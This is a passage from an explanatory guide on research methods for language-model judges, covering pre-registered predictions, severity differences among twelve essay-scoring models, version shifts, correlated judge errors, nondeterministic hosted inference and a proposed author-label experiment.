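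His rule is to apply a locked criterion word for word, without making it easier or harder after seeing the data. Kumar and colleagues broke this rule once, when a clause met its written target but they counted it as missed because the evidence was weak. They disclose the change, which lowered the number of successes from 33 to 32. It would still have been better to record the success and explain the doubt next to it.

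### Ways to cheat a committed record

A researcher can run the sessions first and then lock a prediction that matches the result. An outside timestamp doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the file existed by a certain time. The remedies for searching prompts in private also work here, which are to use an unreleased model or texts that a third party withholds until after the lock. The researcher can also wait until after the lock to draw the random numbers that assign texts to conditions, as *Does the way we write a theory change the program* did. The researcher then can't have run exactly the same sessions before, but could still have learnt the likely answer from similar ones.

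Another trick is to lock several conflicting predictions and reveal only the right one. Two files are enough for model A. If ten judges must each choose between version 1 and version 2, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of choices. A program could write and hash a file for each in seconds, and the researcher could later reveal the one that was right about all ten.

Researchers can counter this by publishing a complete list of the files they locked. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of how AI agents read stored information, lists every file its researchers froze, with its hash, what it covered and how its predictions turned out. In one entry, three predictions held and one failed. Readers should assume that the predictions in any listed file failed until they have seen the file.

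But a researcher can leave files off a list. It is safer to put all the study's predictions in one file and send its hash to someone who will accept only one hash, such as a journal editor. The editor's copy of the hash then shows which file counts, even if the researcher has posted hundreds of others elsewhere.

A prediction can also be too vague to be proved wrong. "Model A will prefer version 2" could mean 51 choices out of 100, or a preference that appears only when version 2 comes first. The file should state the number of sessions, the order of the texts and how unusable replies will be handled. It should also set criteria for success and failure, as Kumar and colleagues did. For model A, 60 or more choices of version 2 in 100 sessions could count as success, 50 or fewer as failure, and anything in between as inconclusive. If the model had no preference and each session were like a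 coin toss, it would reach 60 about 3% of the time.

Before locking the file, the researcher can give a colleague the file and several made-up results, and ask which results would prove the prediction wrong. If the colleague can't tell, the prediction needs rewriting.

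## Twelve models scoring the same essays three times

A prediction that holds for one judge may fail for another, and judges can differ widely on the same text even without an added label. In the preprint *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026), an independent researcher, measured these differences by giving twelve models the same school essays. The study covers 2,377 essays in two languages and took 110,571 model requests, which cost about $460.

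### Why every judge marks every essay

The essays include 977 Portuguese practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national exam for secondary-school pupils. The judges gave each answer five marks from 0 to 200, for a total out of 1,000. The other 1,400 are English essays from ASAP, a public collection from a 2012 scoring competition. Two trained people had marked each English essay independently.

Six of the judges were Claude models, three were Amazon's Nova models, two were Meta's Llama models and one was Qwen3 32B. Every judge marked every essay at least three times, except for one Claude model that became unavailable before it could mark the English essays.

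If judges mark different essays, a difference in their average scores could come from their severity or from the quality of the essays. Suppose a harsh judge marks only strong essays and averages 650, while a lenient judge marks only weak ones and averages 550. The harsh judge then looks 100 points more generous. When both mark the same essays, essay quality affects both averages equally.

Few teachers would mark 977 essays three times, so studies of human examiners usually have many gaps and rely on a statistical model to allow for them. Sunkavalli fitted one too, a many-facet Rasch model. In words, it is:

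log odds of mark k rather than k − 1 = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − repetition effect − difficulty of reaching mark k

A severe judge is therefore less likely to give the higher of two neighbouring marks to an essay of any given quality. The model ranked the judges by severity in the same order as their plain averages did, so the main results don't depend on its assumptions.

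### Equal correlations and unequal marks

Severity is how harshly a judge scores on average compared with other judges of the same texts. Sunkavalli instead measures it relative to the human score. People usually choose judges by correlation with human scores, which can't detect severity. The marks below are made up.

| Essay | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 440 | 240 |
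| 2 | 520 | 480 | 280 |
| 3 | 600 | 640 | 440 |
| 4 | 720 | 680 | 480 |
| Average | 560 | 560 | 360 |

Judge B gives every essay 200 points less than judge A. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation, so both judges have a correlation of 0.94 with the human. But if the pass mark is 600, judge A passes the same two essays as the human and judge B fails all four.

The gap between the most lenient and the harshest real judge was slightly larger. The last column of this table gives the root mean square error, a typical distance from the human score that weights large errors more heavily.

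| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 186 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 |
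| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

That gap is 219 points, while the correlations all lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation, but its typical error is about 50 points larger than Nova 2 Lite's.

The human scores for the Portuguese essays come from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual markers. Claims that a judge is harsher than people are therefore less certain than the 219-point gap, which doesn't depend on the human scores.

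Trained markers also scored the English essays. The two markers' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% apart, depending on the set of essays. The extremes of eleven judges will naturally be further apart than two people, but on a measure of spread that allows for this, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the markers.

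A judge's severity on one exam is a poor guide to its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were at opposite ends of the severity ranking for the Portuguese essays, yet both marked the English essays below the trained markers by about 18% or 19% of the range. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking guide, the order of the judges also changed considerably in English, but barely in Portuguese. This may be why other researchers get different results. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper that also uses a Rasch model, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on an English assessment.

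### What repetition improves

A judge's marks also vary between sessions. Dependability, written φ(k), measures how reproducible a judge's average over k scorings is:

φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + repetition variance / k)

Essay variance reflects real differences between essays, and repetition variance is how much one judge's marks for the same essay vary. For the whole panel, these are about 13,700 and 1,880 squared points. With one scoring, essay variance makes up 13,700 / (13,700 + 1,880) = 0.88 of their sum. Averaging three scorings divides the repetition variance by three, to about 627, and raises that share to 13,700 / (13,700 + 627) = 0.96.

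Nine judges reached 0.80 with a single scoring, and the three Nova models needed two. Much of the variation between repetitions came from the temperature setting of 0.7. Lowering the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the repetition variance, depending on the judge. Severity hardly changed, by at most 9 points.

The formula for φ(k) doesn't use human scores, so a judge that gives every essay 189 points too few can still have excellent dependability. Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical error was 243 points with three scorings per essay. If its marks vary between sessions as much as the average judge's, removing all the remaining random variation would reduce the error only to about 242. Removing its average severity would reduce the error to about 153. The rest of the error comes from disagreement about particular essays, and some of that disagreement must be due to mistakes in the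 human scores.

For the English essays, Sunkavalli compared each judge's error with the typical difference between the two trained markers. The best judge's error was smaller than that difference on one of the four sets (2.63 points against 2.74) and larger on the other three, including one where it was 3.54 against 1.88.

### Twelve essays to identify a model

A study that lasts several days also has to check that each judge is still the same model. It can do this with an identity canary, a small fixed set of texts that the judge scores again at intervals.

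Sunkavalli used twelve essays that were not part of the main data. Every judge was due to score them at a temperature of zero at the start of data collection, between the two days and at the end. Sunkavalli planned to stop and discard a judge's data if its marks on these essays shifted.

No such shift occurred, but Claude Sonnet 4 produced no marks for any of the twelve essays in a later sweep because Amazon Bedrock, the service that hosted the judges, had closed the model to the study's account after it finished the Portuguese essays. Sunkavalli kept the model's Portuguese marks and did not replace it with another judge.

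This failure was easy to detect because any ordinary request would also have failed. It provides little evidence about whether twelve essays can reveal a quiet change in a model that still answers. Sonnet 4 completed only one sweep, less than three minutes before its last Portuguese essay, so there was no earlier sweep for comparison.

The withdrawal was also partly foreseeable. According to *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the list of models due for retirement from AWS, the hosting service, Sonnet 4 became a legacy model on 14 April 2026. New customers can't use legacy models, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using them. Sonnet 4 was retired on 14 October. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both Llama judges are now on the list too, with retirement dates in March and April 2027, so anyone who wants to repeat the study with them on Bedrock has only a few months.

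### Five changes of version

When a model used as a judge becomes unavailable, researchers often replace it with the next version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company on the Portuguese essays. The table reports agreement as quadratically weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement with the human scores and penalises large disagreements most.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Agreement before | Agreement after |
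|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

(Rounding explains why two of the shifts differ by a point from the averages in the earlier table.)

Sunkavalli used a permutation test to check whether these shifts could be due to chance. The test subtracts the old version's score from the new version's score for each essay. If the two versions were equally severe, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. A program flips the signs at random, calculates the average shift for each of the five pairs and records the largest. Repeating this many times shows how large the largest of the five shifts could be by chance. All five real shifts were larger than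 99% of these chance results.

With 977 essays, even a small shift will be statistically significant, so the size of the shift matters more. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its pupils' marks would fall by 13% of the scale with no change in their writing. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, telling a judge that a story outline was its own rather than another model's changed the score by about 7% of the scale. Changing the judge's version partway through such a study could easily hide an effect of that size or create a false one.

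Because the judges ran on a company's servers, a shift may come from the software around a model, not the model itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) removed this uncertainty by using downloadable models, with the exact files fixed, to score proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on 48 specially chosen proposals, but on 220 others the difference could have been due to chance.

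Mistral Small 3.2 was more lenient on average than version 3.1, but it had a worse problem because it gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote different and relevant comments about each proposal, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem. Paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the variation in its scores.

### Detecting and correcting a shift

Sunkavalli also worked out how many essays a user would need to detect a change of version. The user scores the same essays with both versions and tests whether the average difference is zero. In simulations with the collected marks, the test with 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus models took about 100 essays. With 20 essays, the standard error of the average difference is between 10 and 23 points, so the test can easily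 miss a 19-point shift.

The monitor gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a user who ran it every week would get two or three a year. The old version must also score the essays before the company withdraws it.

Once users know the shift, they can subtract it. In Sunkavalli's simulations, anchoring each version to 100 essays with human marks reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average. The method helped much less with individual essays, where the typical error, averaged over the judges, fell from 191 points to 160.

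With a pass mark of 600 and the human scores taken as correct, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the pupils would still get the wrong result.

One reason is that severity may depend on essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern, so Sunkavalli checked the English essays by sorting them with one marker's scores and measuring severity against the other's. The pattern remained in two sets, was absent in one and reversed in one. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models tend to give short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people do.

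Where this happens, subtracting one number from every score can't correct the judge. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so a correction that helped at one end would do harm at the other. They recommend scoring a fixed set of texts, in about 200 requests, before adopting a new version:

- If most scores are the same, don't use the new version.
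- If the order of the texts has changed by more than it does between two runs of one version, score everything again or keep the old version.
- If only the average has moved, correct the scores.

They set the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, and have since tried them on two new pairs of models. Both pairs needed only a correction, so those trials didn't test the other two rules.

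### Registered predictions that failed

Sunkavalli's original plan fixed the hypotheses, exclusions and analyses before the main collection, but did not include the monitor or the corrections. Sunkavalli amended the plan after a pilot with 30 essays, before the English collection began and before anyone had computed a statistic on the main data.

The preprint acknowledges that no outsider can confirm when the plan was frozen. The plan's hash is in a repository that Sunkavalli controls, and a matching copy of the plan went to the Open Science Framework only on 28 August 2026, after data collection.

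One registered hypothesis was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half the essays and subtracted it from the scores on the other half. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the hypothesis failed the registered test. The largest change in agreement was 0.029, below the threshold of 0.107, which came from randomly shuffling the corrections. Real changes smaller than about 0.11 remain possible, because the test could not have detected them.

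Another hypothesis was that new versions would change severity but not agreement with human scores, so anyone who monitored only agreement would miss the change. Severity shifted in all five pairs, but agreement also changed in four, and the result for the fifth was inconclusive. The abstract lists only these two hypotheses as failures, but the registered prediction about accuracy also failed. The plan didn't specify on how many of the four English sets a judge had to match the trained markers, and Sunkavalli chose the stricter reading, under which matching them on one set was not enough.

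The registered prediction about halo, by contrast, was met. Halo is the spread of one overall impression across separate marks, as when a judge gives an essay a higher mark for spelling because its argument is good. To measure it, Sunkavalli subtracted the marks that the Rasch model predicted from the actual marks and calculated how strongly the differences were correlated across criteria. The prediction was that the judges' halo would exceed that of trained people by more than 0.10. It was 0.264 for the judges and 0.148 for the people, so the gap exceeded the threshold by 0.016.

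However, the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays, and the people's came from English essays scored on different criteria. After a reviewer objected, Sunkavalli collected 7,700 more responses so that judges and people could be compared on the same essays and criteria. This comparison reversed the direction of the difference. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59.

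The new result isn't final either. The human markers' halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in the first calculation and from 0.36 to 0.59 in the second, although their marks were the same. The measure therefore depends heavily on which other marks enter the model. Sunkavalli considers the question open and admits that a failed prediction might not have led to a second check.

The second halo check, the monitor, the corrections and the pass-mark calculations came after registration, so they are exploratory. A test in which six judges marked each criterion in a separate request is also exploratory. Marking the criteria separately lowered the judges' median halo from 0.31 to 0.16.

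### Whether different judges make different mistakes

Using several judges works well against these problems only if the judges' mistakes are independent, so that they can cancel out. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested for this independence with judges that chose the better of two answers.

In the first test, a single model voted several times. On one dataset, the correlation between the errors of these votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 1 would mean that every vote made the same errors. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This small gain is weaker evidence of correlated errors than it looks, because a judge that is right less than half the time should get worse with independent votes. Predictions of each jury's accuracy are better evidence.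 On this dataset, they were typically wrong by 7.8 percentage points when calculated assuming independence, but by only 0.8 when calculated with the measured correlation.

Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have done. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much independent information as this number of judges:

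effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Kohli used nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong at once. Items that were hard for everyone explained only a small part of the shortfall.

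More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard set of answer pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together are worth about 1.4 independent judges.

Researchers disagree about whether using judges from different model families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on product labelling, found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was much lower,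 at 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from different companies still did better by themselves, at 93.3%, because the small models were much less accurate.

These correlations concern right and wrong answers, but judges can also share a tendency to mark harshly. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve judges scored the Portuguese essays lower than the human markers did, and all eleven judges that scored the English essays were harsher than the trained markers on every set. The average of all twelve judges on the Portuguese essays is still 88 points below the human scores. Adding similar judges would make that average steadier but would not bring it closer to the human scores.

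## A pre-registered reliability test that hosted models failed

Even at a temperature of zero, some of Sunkavalli's judges sometimes gave the same essay different marks. These changes can be mistaken for the effect of a label, so it helps to know how often they happen. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to study a different question, but they had fixed in advance how consistent their judge had to be. The judge fell so far short of that requirement that they never reached their original question.

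### What the judge had to observe

Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a judge can tell from the first steps of a solution whether the final answer will be right. GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, saw the first quarter, half, three quarters or all of a solution and replied A or B, one meaning "correct" and the other "incorrect". They calculated the judge's confidence in each solution from the probabilities it gave the two letters, and ranked each problem's four solutions by confidence.

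In an early version, swapping the meanings of A and B tended to reverse the ranking. The researchers therefore asked every question twice, once each way, and averaged the results.

For the main run, they repeated a tenth of the measurements and required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the original and repeated rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation. The median was 0.40, and 29 of the 31 rankings they could compare had correlations below 0.90.

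They then had the judge rank ten solutions directly instead. They sent 100 requests, waited at least 24 hours and sent the same requests again. At least 99 of the rankings had to be identical, but only 78 were.

The engineering checks found nothing wrong. All 3,312 requests in the main run got a reply without a retry. In the second test, file hashes confirmed that the requests matched the plan, every reply was valid, and the model name and other details returned by the provider stayed the same. One of those details, a "fingerprint" meant to identify the provider's system, was blank both times, so it couldn't show whether the system had changed.

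### What softer measures would have shown

Zhu and Zhang could have described the second test as a success if they had not registered a threshold. The table shows the same 100 repeated requests scored in three ways.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All ten solutions in the same order | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| Same solution in first place | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Pairs of solutions in the same order | 4,436 of 4,500 (98.6%) |

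The last figure is so high because each ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, and swapping two neighbours changes the order of only one pair. Of the 22 changed rankings, 11 differed by a single swap and the other 11 by nearly five on average, so the changes weren't all trivial.

In the main run, too, reporting the judge's confidence without its rankings would have made the judge look very stable. Its confidence in a solution typically changed by only 0.007 when the measurement was repeated, well within the registered limit of 0.03.

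Pre-registering the 99% requirement didn't make it the right one. For a researcher who needs only the winner, the relevant figure is 95%. Zhu and Zhang recommend choosing the measure that matches the intended conclusion, and they admit that they set both thresholds without first measuring what a judge could achieve. A pilot of about a thousand requests, costing roughly three yuan, would have shown that neither threshold was achievable. They now advise researchers to run such a pilot, and to simulate whether a sound judge would pass, before setting a threshold.

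Even with this judge's 95% consistency, an experimenter who counted how often the winner changed after adding a label would find about five changes in 100 if the label had no effect. Repeating the blind condition would reveal this background rate.

### Near-ties and other providers

The first failure was largely due to the choice of problems. In about 84% of them, GPT-4o mini's four solutions were all correct or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The two closest solutions in a group typically differed in confidence by 0.0000000003, but repeating a measurement changed the confidence by about 0.007, so their order on the second attempt was mostly luck.

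More repetitions wouldn't have fixed this. Zhu and Zhang simulated taking up to 500 answers per measurement, which would have needed 748,000 requests, and the rankings still failed to meet the threshold in all 500 simulations. They acknowledge that judges comparing clearly different solutions may do much better.

The researchers first blamed the second failure on a change in the system overnight. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. The typical share of identical rankings was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so waiting overnight made almost no difference. When they repeated the test over five more days, the shares were 81.5% and 81.0%.

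They also sent the requests to models from four providers, ten times each. All four fell well short of 99%.

| Model | Identical rankings on the same day (median) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.5% |
| Mistral Small | 74.0% |

The fingerprints didn't help predict these changes. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, although its rankings did. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day, but rankings with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than rankings with different ones.

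These models aren't the strongest available, and the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to other judges.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

At a temperature of zero, a model picks the word with the highest score each time, but the scores can change slightly depending on how the server does its arithmetic.

A shared server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a different total.

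Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1.00 and four amounts of 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds away each small amount and the total stays at 1.00. If it adds the small amounts first, they make 0.016, and adding 1.00 gives 1.016, which rounds to 1.02.

Suppose this total is a judge's score for writing "good" next, and the score for "fair" is 1.01. The judge writes "fair" with the first order of addition and "good" with the second. Real computers keep more digits, so the order changes the word only when the scores are much closer. But each word affects the ones after it, so a single change can lead to a different verdict.

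Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that hosted models are inconsistent mainly because batch sizes vary. Chugh, a blogger, describes a test in which the company gave a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

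Besides batching, answers can also differ because a server reuses stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this effect and sent every request alone, without batching. The effect could matter for a study of judges, whose sessions often begin with the same long instructions.

### What batch-invariant servers fix

Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so other users' requests should no longer affect the answer. vLLM, a popular program for running models, has a batch-invariant mode, which its guide *Batch Invariance* describes as still in beta. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang.

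Both are for people who run downloadable models on their own or rented hardware. Someone who uses a company's model over the internet can't change how its servers add numbers, and the company has a reason not to do it for them, because it can slow down other requests. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed the whole batch of 11 by 56%.

Zhu and Zhang tried vLLM's batch-invariant mode with a downloadable judge. When the server was otherwise idle, 98.7% of the rankings matched between runs. With eight other streams of requests running, 89.3% matched. These figures exclude malformed rankings, and counting those as disagreements lowers them to 92.8% and 83.0%. The mode helped, but it didn't deliver the exact repeatability it is meant to provide. They tested only one model on one setup, so the fault may not be general. A busy server can also produce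 about as much variation as they saw with the hosted models, although they don't claim that server load caused the variation there.

Even perfect repeatability would leave near-ties, which a trivial change to the prompt could tip.

### Keeping sessions separate

Researchers who use hosted judges can't remove this variation, so they have to measure it with repeated sessions. The sessions must be separate, or one verdict may influence the next. In practice, this means:

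- Start every session with an empty context, containing only the instructions and the material for that verdict.
- Use the programming interface, as Lin recommends, instead of a personal chat account.
- Never continue an earlier conversation. If a judge marks ten essays in one conversation, its later marks can depend on its earlier ones.
- Save the exact request and the full reply, with the date, the time, the settings and the model identifier returned by the provider.
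- Run every condition on every day, in random order.

The returned identifier can reveal that an undated name now points to a different model, but it doesn't replace an identity canary.

Researchers should also check that the provider applied their settings. One provider that Zhu and Zhang tested refused a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6. Another ignored the limit on reply length and exceeded it 39 times over. In one of their own runs, the instruction to switch off reasoning never reached the model, and none of the 100 replies was usable.

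Mistakes in running the sessions can mix them up too. Zhu and Zhang once ran two copies of their program that wrote to the same folder, which left 21 requests with conflicting results. They discarded that day's data and collected it again, but kept a record of the failed attempt.

### A steadier average in a German benchmark

Repeated judgements looked much more stable in *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 39 models for use in German public administration. Its judge, GPT-4o mini, scored qualities such as whether an answer is faithful to its source. The researchers tested the judge by having it score 200 items per task ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable).

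The judge's scores still varied, but the 95% intervals for its average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging hides changes in individual verdicts, so this is consistent with Zhu and Zhang's results. A single item's score typically had a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the items vary independently, the average of 200 scores has a standard deviation of 0.05/√200, or about 0.0035, which gives a 95% interval about 0.014 wide.

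An average this steady can separate good models from bad ones. But neighbouring models in the benchmark often differed by no more than the width of these intervals, so Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the results as broad tiers.

When GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 scored the same items, the standard deviation between judges was two to four times as large as the variation across repeated runs of one judge. On faithfulness, Mistral averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.823. GPT-4o mini often rejected answers that the source only implied, while Llama accepted them.

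### Perfect agreement between unidentified judges

Yin (2026) reports even closer agreement in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*. Yin trained a small Qwen model to refuse to act on claims the evidence doesn't support, which Yin calls boundary-keeping, and compared it with three other models. Two sessions rated the responses without being told which model had written them.

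The sessions agreed on all 160 responses in the main set, 40 from each model. In a second set, which tested whether the models had wrongly refused sound claims, the sessions agreed on 22 of 24. In a third, they agreed on only 100 of 150, because they applied the rating rules differently.

The perfect agreement is limited evidence of reliability because the 160 responses came from only eight problem templates and were easy to rate. The trained model refused correctly every time, while a version trained on mismatched answers did so only 5% of the time.

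In the second set, agreement on 22 of 24 items corresponds to a kappa of 0.70, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. This implies that the sessions would also have agreed on about 72% of these items by chance, given how often each used each rating.

Yin didn't record which models ran the two sessions, so nobody can repeat the ratings with the same judges. If both sessions used the same model, the result shows only that the model's ratings were consistent. Agreement between different models would be stronger evidence, although models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

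Hiding the models' names reduced one source of bias but didn't ensure that the ratings were correct. Yin acknowledges that kappa measures whether raters agree, not whether they are right. A separate automatic judge accepted 56% of the responses from the model trained on mismatched answers, while the two sessions accepted 5%. Yin considers the automatic judge unreliable and may be right, but no human expert checked the ratings.

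### When a judge repeats its mistakes

Another experiment by Zhu and Zhang shows that a judge can be consistent but wrong. They gave Qwen3.7-Plus 85 sets of solutions, each with one correct solution and nine that contained a planted arithmetic error. The judge ranked every set four times, which gave four comparisons for each of the 765 pairs of a correct and a wrong solution.

The judge gave the same verdict all four times in 746 of the 765 comparisons (97.5%), but only about 88% of all its verdicts ranked the correct solution higher. It must therefore have preferred the wrong solution all four times in at least 80 comparisons. A majority vote over the four sessions would have corrected none of these wrong verdicts. Zhu and Zhang could detect them only because they had planted the errors in the solutions and knew which solution was right.

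## How the designs differ, and one study that combines them

Each of the main experiments rules out some explanations for a judge's verdicts and leaves others open. The last column of this table gives one open explanation for each experiment.

| Study | Hidden | Control | Fixed before the verdicts | Judges and repeats | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germani and Spitale | Author of each statement | "A person" and other nationalities | 4,800 statements | 4 judges, 1 rating per condition | The judge rated how well the opinion suited the author |
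| Chae and colleagues | Model that chose each outline | Own and other labels on the same outline | 300 outlines | 10 judges, 3 sessions per condition | The judge stood by a choice it thought it had made |
| Mahbub and Feng | Author's name and two of the judge's own words | Judges that wrote neither answer | Right answers to the questions | 9 judges, both orders | Familiar style without recognition |
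| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Real authors of the papers | Invented economists | 27 versions of each paper | 4 judges, 1 rating per version | The judge already knew the paper |
| Thomas and colleagues | That there was no effect to find | Tasks with a known answer | Prompts, thresholds and a rule for choosing the model | 20 models, 100 items per task | Luck, which new texts would also expose |
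| Zhang | Laws of each invented world | A second judge and a human auditor | Predictions, prompts and criteria | 3 tested models, 5 trials per world | Both judges passed the same bad answers |
| Sunkavalli | Human scores | Trained markers and 12 fixed essays | Hypotheses, exclusions and analyses | 12 judges, at least 3 scorings | Changes in the hosting software |
| Zhu and Zhang | Later steps of each solution | Identical requests sent again | Consistency thresholds | 1 main judge, 100 requests sent twice | Solutions too alike to rank |

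The last four studies fixed predictions or thresholds in advance, but none tested the effect of an author's name. Popov did both, though his registered test used only four documents. The study below combines both elements on a larger set of texts. Nobody has run it, and its figures are illustrative.

It asks whether judges mark a text differently when a well-known model appears to have written it. Four judges from four companies mark 60 texts for clarity, from 0 to 10, under three conditions:

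- no label
- the tested label, "Author: Mistral Large 3"
- a placebo label, such as "Author: Corvane Large 3", which names an invented model

With five sessions for each combination, the study needs 4 × 60 × 3 × 5 = 3,600 requests to models. None of the judges comes from Mistral, so self-preference can't explain an effect of the Mistral name.

### Texts and labels

Sixty little-known writers each write about 400 words explaining something practical, such as how a canal lock works. They write after the companies have released all four judges, keep their drafts to show that no language model helped, and publish nothing until the study ends. Each writer contributes only one text, because ten texts by one person would share that person's habits, and the researchers would learn less from them than from ten texts by different people.

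The texts also have to be plausible under every label. If a writer mentions her grandmother, a judge has good reason to doubt that Mistral Large 3 wrote the text. The researchers therefore ask for impersonal explanations and, before the study starts, replace any that reveal a human author.

Sunkavalli checked for memorised essays by giving a judge the first 150 words of a text, asking for a continuation and comparing it with the original. None of the 22 sets of results suggested memorisation. The same check would work here, and a close match with an unpublished text would mean that the text had leaked.

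The researchers then remove names, workplaces and hidden file information. All three conditions use the same redacted text, so the study needs no separate control for redaction.

The label appears in a short submission form above the text, along with the title and word count. When there is no label, the form has no author line. The researchers use three invented names for the placebo, each used on 20 texts, and check in separate sessions which names the judges recognise.

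### Random order and separate sessions

A program divides the 3,600 calls into five rounds. Each round contains all 720 combinations of judge, text and condition once, in a new random order. If a company withdraws a judge after three rounds, the researchers still have three marks from that judge for each text in each condition. If all the calls were in a single random order, they might have five marks for some combinations and none for others.

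Each session contains one version of one text. A judge that saw the same text under two names could easily work out what the researchers were varying, and its first mark could influence its second. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines cases where a judge can still see an earlier score, for example as a tag on a revised text, and concludes that such scores make judgements less independent.

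Lin suggests adding a unique identifier to each request so that no intermediate software can return a stored reply. The identifier should be random, because a code such as "M-17" for the Mistral condition would act as a second label for that condition.

The program that sends the requests should also catch mistakes as they happen. Zhang's program compared the model name in every reply with the expected one and stopped if they differed. Zhu and Zhang's program counted each request before sending it, including retries, so a run couldn't exceed its planned limit. It could resume an interrupted run only if the saved log matched the start of the plan, which made it harder to discard a batch with unwelcome results and start over.

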